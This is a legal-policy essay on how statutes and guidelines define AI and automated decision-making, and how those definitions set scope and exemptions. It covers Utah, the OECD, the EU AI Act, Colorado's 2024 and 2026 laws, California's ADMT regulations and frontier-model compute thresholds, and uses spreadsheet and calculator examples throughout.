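The article's best-known finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. The abstract gives the same fraction for a sundial, but the two tests differ, because a definition limited to software excludes sundials and may still include a calculator. The part of the article that Weitzel cites for the figure counts the elements of the definitions but does not identify which definitions fail, so readers cannot check the figure. The sample also mixes binding laws with strategy papers, diplomatic declarations and a few bills that never became law. A loose definition in a strategy paper places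 no burden on anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that drafters write loose definitions, but much weaker evidence that many calculators face regulation.

A definition of AI can contain half a dozen elements and still exclude very little. Many definitions require a "machine-based" system, but a wristwatch meets that requirement. Some accept anything "engineered", which would seem to include a sundial, since people design sundials on astronomical principles. Another common requirement, that the output influence a physical or virtual environment, excludes only machines whose output has no effect.

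Defining AI by comparison with humans works no better. The US defense authorization act for 2019 defines AI to include systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning" and similar abilities. Long division takes a person some cognition, so a calculator arguably qualifies. Weitzel's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that convinced some users it was intelligent even though its script fit on a page and a half. A test of resemblance to humans includes weak programs that seem human, and it can miss more powerful systems.

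Legislators also copy one another. According to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), legal definitions of AI almost always belong to one of four families, one of which began with that defense act. A phrase written for one purpose can easily end up in a law with a different purpose.

### A spreadsheet in Utah

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) has one of the shortest definitions, covering any "machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

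Suppose a baker keeps a spreadsheet of supplies. One cell holds an IF formula: if fewer than ten bags of flour remain, it displays "Order flour", and otherwise it displays "OK". Utah's words apply to it as follows:

1. The spreadsheet is a "machine-based system" because it runs on a laptop. The act defines neither "machine" nor "system".
2. "Order flour" is a recommendation. If the file also emailed the supplier, it would be making a decision.
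3. The recommendation influences a real environment, because the baker reads it and buys flour.

The definition does not exclude the formula. The calculator is a harder case, because displaying 56 when somebody enters seven times eight is not a prediction, recommendation or decision in the ordinary sense. AI researchers use "prediction" for an estimate of any unknown value, but the calculator's answer is exact. Spreadsheets and thermostats are better examples for the objection.

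The definition doesn't harm the baker, however, because the act uses it for a voluntary program. A company that wants to try out an AI product may ask a state office for an agreement that relaxes a law hindering it or reduces the fines for breaking one. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it twice. The office can reject applications, and applicants must show technical expertise, enough money, a plan for monitoring risks, and a possible benefit to consumers that may outweigh those risks.

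Utah uses a narrower term where it imposes duties. The state's rules on telling consumers about AI are in a separate chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers systems that are trained on data and designed to simulate human conversation. The baker's formula meets neither condition. The chapter defines the narrower term by adding conditions to the policy act's broad meaning of "artificial intelligence technology".

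### What "infers" leaves out

Utah's wording closely follows a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. The main difference is that the OECD's version also required "human-defined objectives". Under the OECD's 2023 revision, the objectives may be implicit, and the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions. Versions of this wording appear in the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and several American state laws, so the scope of their definitions depends heavily on the meaning of "infers".

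Weitzel thinks requiring a system to infer excludes almost nothing. In older, logic-based AI, a program infers when it applies rules to known facts to reach a new statement. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it can infer that A is bigger than C. The baker's formula does something similar with the fact that seven bags remain. In machine learning, where a program extracts patterns from data, inference means applying the resulting model to a new case. A chart that converts cups to liters could be called a very small model. Weitzel concludes that a mercury thermometer infers too, because it turns heat into a statement about the temperature.

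This reading ignores the word "how". The definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and a thermometer doesn't work out how to show the temperature, because its maker did that. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post explaining the definition, supports this point. The phrase "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the stage at which developers build a system, when a model emerges from data. That suggests a usable limiting principle based on who worked out the method. A spam filter that learns its rules from thousands of labeled emails is AI, while the baker's spreadsheet is not, because the baker wrote the flour rule.

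But the OECD does not apply the principle consistently. Its post also counts as AI systems whose knowledge people write by hand, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its example of an implicit objective is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop", which has the same form as the baker's formula. The OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, and says that a particular use may call for additional criteria.

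The difficulty comes from expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by specialists. A simple expert system for diagnosing disease is a long list of IF formulas. Most people who study AI want to include it, and nobody wants to include the baker's formulas, but the definition doesn't specify how many rules separate the two.

### Europe's annex of techniques

The EU's AI Act went through several definitions of AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, included the first in its April 2021 proposal. Software counted as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex and it could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating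 probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimization methods. The proposal would have let the Commission update the annex.

A list of techniques looks more certain than a general description because a developer can check a technique against it. But critics, including several governments, argued that the text did not separate AI from ordinary software because its list included statistical techniques. Statistics is much older than AI, and office software has offered it for decades. A spreadsheet can fit a straight line through last month's sales with one command, so a baker who used that line to estimate Saturday's sales would have been using AI under the definition.

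In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped statistical approaches from its version of the definition and kept machine learning and logic-based methods. The European Parliament preferred a general definition close to the OECD's. The final Act of 2024 follows the OECD's definition and has no annex of techniques.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the final definition, Article 3(1), into seven elements. The baker's spreadsheet meets most of them easily. It runs on a machine and produces a recommendation that can affect the world. The definition allows its objective to be implicit and says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. The spreadsheet also meets the requirement of some autonomy, because the guidelines treat a system as partly independent if a person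 types in the data and the system generates the output by itself.

On the remaining element, inference, the Act gives guidance that the OECD's definition lacks. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes software that only carries out "rules defined solely by natural persons". This excludes both the flour formula and the calculator.

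Weitzel grants that recital 12 probably excludes calculators. However, the sentence that the article attributes to the recital, about systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas", comes from a UK bill reproduced in the article's appendix.

Weitzel's more serious objection is to the recital's statement that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". The mathematician Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, which reads and changes one symbol at a time on a paper tape, can carry out any computation that any computer can. By that reasoning, even the largest language model is basic data processing repeated many times. The argument is sound against that phrase alone, but it does not affect the recital's exclusion of rules written solely by people, which depends on how a program was made, not what operations it performs. Two programs can do the same arithmetic even if a person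 chose the numbers in one and a training process found them in the other.

### What the Commission leaves out

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. They sort familiar kinds of software as follows:

| System | AI system? | Ground in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet or database without AI features | No | Follows fixed rules that people wrote |
| Dashboard of sales by region | No | Describes data and recommends nothing |
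| Forecast of a shop's daily sales from past averages | No | A basic statistical rule performs as well |
| Chess program that looks ahead by preset rules | No | Does not learn from data |
| Early medical expert system | Yes | Reasons from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Spam filter trained on labeled emails | Yes | Learned its method from data |

The table gives the answers most people would want for the bakery, but the reasons are less satisfactory. People wrote the rules of both the chess program and the medical system, and neither learns from data. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and the chess program works by searching through possible moves and replies. The OECD's post treats Deep Blue, a far stronger program of the same general kind, as AI.

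The sales forecast is a problem for the principle that depends on who worked out the method. If the spreadsheet calculates average daily sales and uses the result to predict tomorrow's, the crucial number comes from data rather than a person. The guidelines acknowledge that such a system may technically rely on machine learning but exclude it because its performance is so basic. That result is sensible, but Article 3(1) sets no minimum level of performance.

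The guidelines also exclude systems that help with mathematical optimization, including "linear or logistic regression methods", because these do not go beyond basic data processing. One sign of this is that people have used a system in an established way for many years. A technique could therefore stop counting as AI as it ages, even though age does not make it less harmful. Ordinary usage changes in a similar way, as the OECD's post notes that the public once thought of software that reads printed text as AI and no longer does.

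Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and assessing creditworthiness is one of the uses the Act regulates most strictly. The guidelines do not make clear whether they exclude credit scoring by regression or only the use of regression to speed up other calculations. If they exclude credit scoring, a bank could avoid the strict rules by choosing an older method, and a refused applicant would be no better off. A reading narrow enough to exclude the baker would then also exclude conduct the law was meant to cover.

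The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. The Commission must explain the Act's central term but cannot change it, whereas the two American agencies may "further define" a swap.

### Where the duties fall

The Act's breadth matters less than this suggests, because most of its duties apply only to particular uses of AI. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under it, but this is a slight overstatement. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required everyone who provides an AI system, or uses one professionally, to take measures so that their staff understand AI well enough. A baker whose spreadsheet counted as AI would have had that duty but few others.

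The heavier obligations come in tiers. The Act bans some practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, with an exception for health and safety. It requires disclosure in some cases, such as when people are talking to a machine. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which depend partly on a compute threshold. The high-risk tier has the longest list of duties, covering risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

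A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as an elevator or a medical device. Weitzel objects, correctly, that finding out which marine equipment qualifies means reading international maritime conventions, but companies that sell safety equipment for ships have to know those conventions anyway. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

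The general definition matters inside those areas. Suppose a school adapts the baker's formula to display "admit" if an exam score is at least 60 and "reject" otherwise. School admissions are on the list, so whether the school's supplier owes the full set of duties depends on whether the spreadsheet is an AI system. Recital 12 excludes the formula because a person chose the cutoff, but it would not exclude software that had learned whom to admit from ten years of earlier decisions.

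This line is reasonable because an applicant can see the number 60 and dispute it, while a trained model may repeat a bias that nobody wrote down. Still, a person can write an unfair rule and apply it to thousands of people. The Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring leaves the same gap, since it covers AI systems but not a scoring formula that officials wrote by hand. EU data protection law fills part of that gap by limiting important decisions made solely by automated means, whatever the technique.

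Article 6(3) also exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without influencing new ones, or prepare for an assessment. A program that sorts school applications into folders could qualify. Systems that build profiles of individuals never do. The 2024 text requires providers who rely on the exemption to record their reasoning and register the system. The exemption spares providers of harmless tools a long procedure, but it also lets a company with something to hide make the initial judgment about its own product.

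The Commission can amend the Annex III list, considering factors such as a system's purpose, its autonomy, and its potential harms and benefits. It can add or remove uses within the eight areas but cannot add a ninth area, and the Parliament or the Council can block an amendment. This delegation is narrower than the one in swaps law, which extends to the definition itself.

In another of Weitzel's absurd cases, a hiring app for outdoor workers needs a weather app to estimate how many people to call in. Hiring is a high-risk use, and the Act does not say where one "system" ends and another begins, so the weather app might become subject to the high-risk rules. Those rules could also apply to the free code libraries that almost every program uses.

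The danger is smaller than the example implies, because the duties fall mainly on the provider of the hiring system. Article 25 requires that provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help it needs, and exempts most free and open-source components. The weather company might have to answer questions, which is much less than complying with the whole regime. Uncertainty about the boundary could still make companies reluctant to connect their products to a regulated one.

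### Late guidance and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's definition and its bans took effect on February 2, 2025. The Commission approved its guidelines on the definition four days later and formally adopted them only on July 29. Guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with practical examples, were due by February 2, 2026, six months before most of the high-risk duties were to begin, but the Commission also missed that date. This delay was more damaging because the Act limits the reach of its broad definition through a list of uses, and companies needed the examples to tell whether their systems fell under it.

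The EU responded by postponing the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the resulting regulation moves the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, without changing their content in any of the eight areas. Other high-risk duties are postponed until August 2028. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, accordingly shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The disclosure rules started on August 2, 2026, as planned.

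The package also simplified obligations for smaller organizations and added restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mostly given itself more time. That is fair on the question of breadth, because none of these changes narrows the general definition or settles what "infers" means. It is also too early to know whether the high-risk list limits the definition's effects in practice, because the duties attached to the list do not apply until the end of 2027.

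### Is a broad definition harmless if the duties are narrow?

Drafters often answer the calculator objection by pointing to the rest of the statute. A briefing for Colorado's AI task force, published by the Colorado General Assembly, noted that the definition is often broad and that "the gatekeeping happens in other parts of the law", such as a requirement of significant effects. In Utah, for example, the baker's spreadsheet counts as AI, but the baker has no obligations. In the EU, the baker would have almost none even if a court disagreed with the Commission's guidelines and counted the spreadsheet as AI.

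Where a duty does apply, though, the definition can decide a real case, as it would for the school or the bank. A broad definition also creates costs for companies that turn out to have no duties, since they must show that their product is not on the list or that an exemption applies. Large companies can absorb that expense more easily than small ones. Some states have tried to reduce it by exempting calculators and spreadsheets by name.

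The reply also depends on the definition staying in the law it was written for. In 2020 Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act to coordinate federal research. The act took its definition of AI from the OECD's 2019 wording, whose breadth hardly mattered in a statute about research. Five years later the House of Representatives used the same definition for a very different purpose.

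### A definition that would have switched laws off

A budget bill that the House passed on May 22, 2025 would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The bill used the 2020 act's definition of AI. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to materially influence or replace human decision-making.

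The baker's formula fits this definition if the baker chose ten bags after analyzing last year's sales in the spreadsheet. The process then derives from data analytics, and "Order flour" is a simplified output that influences a decision. The definition's wording resembles the statistical part of the EU's 2021 annex. Critics had objected that this part would burden ordinary software with duties.

Here a broad definition would have burdened the people whom state laws protect, not those who make or use software, because it would have enlarged an immunity. The provision's opponents therefore made the absurd-consequences argument that technology companies usually make. They argued that the definition would cover nearly every program that sorts, scores or recommends, so states would lose laws that few people think of as AI laws. Possible examples included local bans on software that recommends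 rents to landlords, and New York's limits on the feeds social media companies show to minors.

The provision's exceptions addressed the most extreme version of this argument. States could have kept enforcing laws that carried criminal penalties and general laws that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. A ban on racial discrimination in housing would have survived because it applies to landlords whether or not they use software. The exception for general laws gave much less protection to laws written specifically for software. For example, a rule requiring a person to review every speed-camera ticket has no equivalent for tickets that officers write by hand, so it might have been unenforceable for a decade.

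The first premise of the opponents' argument was partly right. The law would not have covered everything a computer does, but it would have covered much more than its supporters implied by talking about AI. The second premise was stronger than in the calculator case, because suspending a rule about rents or speed cameras to help AI companies compete harms some people, while calling a spreadsheet AI is odd but harmless if the label has no legal consequences.

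The Senate tried compromises, including one that tied the pause to federal broadband money and another that shortened it to five years and exempted more laws, such as some on children's safety. On July 1, 2025, it voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The vote is poor evidence that the definition was decisive, because governors and state attorneys general opposed any such ban on state laws, however narrowly Congress defined AI. Better wording could have protected the speed-camera rule, but these officials would still have opposed the ban.

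Weitzel advises legislators to decide whether a definition should err toward covering too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should err toward covering too much, because the worst outcome is a weapon that escapes it, while a telemarketing law can err toward covering too little. By the same reasoning, a definition in a law that overrides other laws should be narrow, because whatever it covers by accident loses protection that a legislature chose to give. Exceptions would work less well than a narrow definition, because drafters would have to foresee every state rule worth keeping.

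In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Weitzel's appendix lists the executive order among the documents with no definition of AI. The officials who choose which state laws to challenge therefore also decide, at least at first, what counts as an AI law.

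## Colorado and California: lists of exempt tools

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It answered the calculator objection by listing eighteen kinds of technology that would not normally count as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checking and anti-virus software. The act never took effect, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law that has its own list. California's privacy regulations contain a similar list.

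### Four filters

The 2024 act imposed its main duties only on systems that passed four filters:

1. The system had to be an "artificial intelligence system". Colorado's definition closely followed the OECD's, including the requirement that the system infer.
2. It had to be "high-risk", meaning that in use it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one.
3. A substantial factor was anything an AI system generated that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome".
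4. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on what terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

The list of areas was the main limit on the law's scope. Within those areas, the "substantial factor" test excluded very little. For example, if a manager asked a chatbot to summarize job interview notes, the summary assisted in the hiring decision and could have altered the outcome by leaving out the candidate's best answer.

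Colorado's act required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by the software. A company that used one also needed a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment. It had to notify people before a decision, explain unfavorable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce these duties, as IRMI, an insurance industry publisher, explains. So the act could not have set off a wave of private suits like the one under California's wiretap law.

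### A landlord's spreadsheet

Suppose a Denver property company with a hundred employees scores applicants for its apartments in a spreadsheet. An applicant gets 50 points for a monthly income of at least three times the rent, 30 for a credit score of 650 or more, and 20 for never having been evicted. Below 60 points, the sheet displays "Decline". An applicant with a monthly income of $4,400, a credit score of 720 and no evictions applies for an apartment that rents for $1,500. The income is $100 too low, so the applicant scores 50 points and is refused.

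Most of the filters are easy to apply, because housing is on the list of areas and the score determines the outcome. It is harder to say whether the spreadsheet is an AI system. A person chose the points, but Colorado's definitions had no equivalent of the recital in the EU's AI Act that excludes rules written solely by people. If the company instead used the spreadsheet's regression command to calculate the points from past tenants' payment records, the method would come from data, and the spreadsheet would be an AI system on most readings.

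The company might then point out that the list of exempt technologies included spreadsheets. But a listed technology lost its exemption if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. This spreadsheet did, so the company would have owed the full set of duties.

### An exemption that exempted nothing

A listed tool lost its exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but the law defined only such tools as high-risk in the first place. Adding tools to the list or removing them would therefore not have changed anybody's duties.

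The same was true of the last item on the list, chatbots whose terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The high-risk rules applied to a chatbot that screened tenants but not to one that suggested recipes, regardless of their terms.

Two other exemptions lacked that condition and did have an effect. One covered systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", a phrase that also appears in the EU's AI Act, and the other covered some systems that look for patterns in past decisions. The act did not define "narrow procedural task", so the property company could have argued that adding up points was one, which would have been a better defense than the list offered.

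The list may still have been sensible drafting. A worried shop owner could learn from it that ordinary software was safe, while a landlord who scored tenants in Excel was still covered. But readers had to go past the word "spreadsheets" to avoid being misinformed, and then they faced the same question as before. Judges also usually presume that every clause of a statute does something, so a court might have strained to give the list an effect that its words did not have.

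### Delays, a lawsuit and a new start

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, and business objections to its breadth continued. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a bill from that year's special session, would have narrowed the act by reducing its eight areas to employment and public safety, while leaving the list of exempt tools unchanged. It would also have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, and postponed the start to August 2027.

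That bill would have let the property company score tenants by any method, but it would also have let a bank decide on mortgages with the most advanced model available. Removing areas from the law fixes overbreadth only by leaving whole classes of decision uncovered. The bill did not become law, and the legislature moved the start date to June 30, 2026 and kept the definitions.

National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays, unsuccessful amendments and a federal lawsuit before the state replaced the act. The AI company xAI challenged the act in court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed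 the replacement on May 14.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could delay it. The new law drops the earlier act's duty of care against discrimination, risk management programs and impact assessments, and it no longer covers legal services. The remaining duties are mostly notice and explanation. A company must post a notice that it uses the technology. Within thirty days of an unfavorable decision, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and tell the person how to correct wrong data and request human review of the result.

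### From artificial intelligence to automated decisions

The rewrite regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of artificial intelligence. The term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as a score or ranking, that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition does not require the technology to infer or learn, so the property company's spreadsheet meets it even if a person chose every number.

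Taken alone, Colorado's new definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) also covers a pocket calculator. When a loan officer types in an applicant's salary and debts, the calculator processes personal data, computes a ratio, and assists a decision about that applicant. The duties apply to ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and a debt ratio often does. The definition alone would therefore lead to the regulated calculator that critics of AI definitions had for years described as a hypothetical.

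The new list prevents it. It names fourteen technologies, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checking and web hosting, and a listed tool no longer loses its exemption even when it drives a decision. The legislature also dropped the phrase "or any similar technology", which had followed web hosting at the end of the 2024 list.

Only the exemption for spreadsheets has a condition. They must "require human analysis" and use no machine learning, foundation models or large language models. If the property company's sheet displays 50 points and an employee reads the application and decides, the sheet is exempt. If it displays "Decline" and the employee only sends the letter, there is no human analysis and the company owes the notices. It is uncertain whether the regression version is exempt, because the law does not define machine learning. Whether regression counts is as open to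 argument as it was in Europe.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) told the attorney general that legislators deliberately put a condition on spreadsheets and not on the other thirteen items, so those tools are exempt whatever methods they use. This is a strong reading of the text, and it makes sense for spam filters, nearly all of which learn from data. But a database query can add up the same 50, 30 and 20 points as a spreadsheet, and "databases" are exempt without any condition. If the exemption depends only on the name of the software, the company can escape the law by moving its formula from a spreadsheet to a database.

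CCIA's own description of the exemptions as "function-based" provides a better limiting principle. A database's function is to store and retrieve records, so a product that ranks tenants does something else, even if it runs on a database and the seller calls it one. This principle isn't in the list, so the attorney general or a court would have to supply it.

### What counts as influence

For tools not on the exempt list, the law's coverage depends on whether their outputs "materially influence" a decision. An output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) describes this test as somewhat narrower than the old one, under which it was enough that an output could alter the result.

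CCIA objected that the test was still too broad, because a forecast that a shift needs 40 workers "constrains" later decisions about who works it. A forecast built from sales figures processes no personal data and evaluates no individual, however, which weakens the example. CCIA's complaint about cutoffs is stronger. It wanted an output to fall outside the test if other factors had comparable weight, and companies do need to know whether a score that counts for a fifth of a decision is minimal.

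The legislature expressly allowed the attorney general to clarify the phrase with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how this can help. In one example, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores, and the draft requires a disclosure to the rejected candidate, contrary to CCIA's suggestion. In another, a landlord uses a system to set a deposit at $2,500 when other tenants paid as little as $1,500. In a third, a landlord charges two months' rent because software rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.

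Another example involves a program that helps people buy homes. An automated system finds that an applicant's income exceeds the $75,000 limit, an employee reviews the result, and the applicant gets a refusal with an explanation. This comparison takes one formula. It would seem to be exempt in a spreadsheet if an employee analyzes the result, but the draft treats it as covered in other software. The applicant has the same interest in an explanation either way.

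According to the law firm Seyfarth, the department proposed two standards in August for when an output is more than minimal and asked the public to choose between them. Both included a presumption of influence that a company could rebut. Businesses were still unhappy after a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption went beyond the statute. He also objected to the attorney general's assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", because neither word was defined and the assurance was not binding. The Supreme Court had found the same fault with the Justice Department's assurances in *Van Buren*, although here the penalties are civil and a company usually gets sixty days to correct a violation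 before the state sues.

### Chatbots on conditions

The rewrite exempts a chatbot if it is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision and its terms prohibit using its output in such decisions. ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify.

The words "by a person" do not specify whose intention matters. Suppose the property company violates a general chatbot's terms by pasting in rental applications and asking it to rank them. If the company's intention counts, the exemption rightly does not apply. But it would then exempt almost nothing, because people who use a chatbot to influence a decision usually intend to do so. CCIA fears that a developer could lose its exemption because a customer misused its chatbot, and asked for a rule to prevent this.

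That request is reasonable for developers, whose disclosure duties already apply only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. It is risky for everyone else because the exemption determines whether the technology is ADMT at all. If only the developer's intention counted, the property company could claim that it had used no ADMT and owed the applicants nothing. A rule could protect the developer and still treat the company that did the ranking as a user of covered technology.

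### California's narrower test

California's 2025 privacy regulations also define ADMT by personal information and computation, but they reach a different result. An earlier draft covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, while the final version covers only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules for significant decisions begin to apply on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

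Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. California's regulations apply only to businesses with revenue above about $28 million and those that handle a lot of personal data, while Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

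California's regulations list calculators, spreadsheets, databases and other familiar tools as exempt, provided they do not replace human decision-making. That condition nearly repeats the definition, so the list, like Colorado's first one, removes almost nothing from the definition's scope. The table applies the successive rules to the landlord's spreadsheet, assuming the company is large enough for California's rules to apply.

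| Version of the spreadsheet | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 law | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points set by hand; "Decline" is final | Covered if the sheet is an AI system | Covered | Covered |
| Points set by hand; employee analyzes the file and decides | Covered if the sheet is an AI system | Exempt | Not covered |
| Points learned from past tenants; employee analyzes the file and decides | Covered | Probably covered if the score affects the result | Not covered |

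California's test makes a list of exempt tools unnecessary, because a calculator never replaces the competent loan officer who uses it. The test is also easier to apply, since a business that assigns a trained reviewer knows it is outside the rules. But a qualified reviewer may still follow the score nearly every time, and an applicant harmed by a biased score then has no rights under the regulations. Where the regulations do apply, they require more than Colorado's law does, because the business generally has to offer either a way to opt out of the technology or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

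### What naming a tool settles

Listing exempt tools settles cases that a definition leaves open to argument. If the law exempts calculators by name, a loan officer does not have to work out whether a calculator makes inferences, and opponents of the law lose their best-known example of its absurd consequences. Listing works when a tool's name describes nearly everything people do with it. That is reasonably true of calculators and firewalls, but not of spreadsheets and databases, because people can build almost any decision rule in them.

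Exemptions that name a tool also go out of date faster than exemptions that describe what a tool does. In 2024 Colorado exempted spreadsheets without mentioning how they worked. Two years later the legislature removed spreadsheets with language models from the exemption, and a company may now have to ask whether a spreadsheet "uses" a model that came with the program but that nobody has switched on. Spell-checkers are changing too, and programs that once underlined errors now rewrite whole letters. The attorney general may "implement and clarify" the law, but this power is unlikely to include adding or deleting an exemption, so the list will probably change only when the legislature amends it.

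As in *Holy Trinity*, a list of exemptions suggests that the law covers everything else, and Colorado strengthened that inference by deleting "any similar technology". For example, a machine that grades multiple-choice entrance exams is not on the list. It processes personal data, and its score can determine who gets into a school. Covering it is not absurd, because a student rejected after the machine misread a pencil mark has good reason to want a person to look. Unlisted tools that do not materially influence a consequential decision remain outside the law, so the inference is much less harmful in Colorado than it could have been in *Holy Trinity*. However, Colorado's list has no equivalent of the factors that the 2012 swap rule supplied for unlisted contracts.

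### The systems that get out

Consumer groups complain that the law is too weak. After an October 26 hearing on the draft rules, the privacy organization EPIC reported that it had joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. The argument against the exemptions is that an unconditional exemption protects a tool even when it does harm. For example, an employer could reject every cover letter in which a spell-checker flags more than three errors. This would hurt people who learned English as adults the most, and the employer could argue that the law does not apply because spell-checking is exempt. Colorado's 2024 list would not have exempted the spell-checker in this case.

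Some of the broader exclusions are more worrying than the list of tools, because they cover things companies already do on a large scale. The rewrite excludes nine categories from the definition of a consequential decision. Several, such as routine scheduling, apply only where the activity does not materially influence somebody's access to a job or service, so they exclude little. Others, including advertising and activities relating to fraud prevention, have no such limit. The advertising exclusion seems to cover software that chooses who sees an apartment listing. Under the fraud exclusion, if a program wrongly flags an applicant's pay stubs as forged and the landlord refuses the application, the applicant may have no right under this law to an explanation or a human review. The fraud exclusion ends with a reference to controls "required under state or federal law", and that phrase may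 limit the whole exclusion or only its last item.

There are good reasons to keep some details of fraud detection secret, since a forger could learn from an explanation what to change. But the law already addresses this separately by excusing disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programs. Exempting fraud detection entirely also removes the right to ask for a human review, which reveals much less than an explanation. The law also exempts tools used "solely to summarize" information for human review, so a landlord need not tell applicants that a language model condensed their files, even if the summary left out a reference that would have helped them.

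Existing discrimination law still applies to all these systems, and the rewrite expressly preserves it, but an applicant who never learns that software was involved will find that law hard to use. IRMI notes that under the 2024 act, a business that relied on one of the separate exemptions for activities and industries had to prove that it qualified. The rewrite does not repeat that rule.

The law also provides for little enforcement. It gives private persons no new right to sue, and the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an additional employee. In January 2028 and January 2029, the attorney general must report how many actions the department has filed and how often it has let companies correct a violation. The reporting duty and the right to a correction period both expire at the start of 2030.

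## Frontier model laws: thresholds of compute and company size

Colorado exempted calculators by name. Laws on the most powerful AI models instead apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A laptop performing a trillion operations a second would take about three million years to reach it.

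California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) combines this number with a loose description. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" about as broadly as the OECD does, so people could again argue over whether a baker's spreadsheet infers anything. That argument would have no practical effect, because no duty depends on that definition alone. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The spreadsheet is not a foundation model, and its computation is clearly below the threshold.

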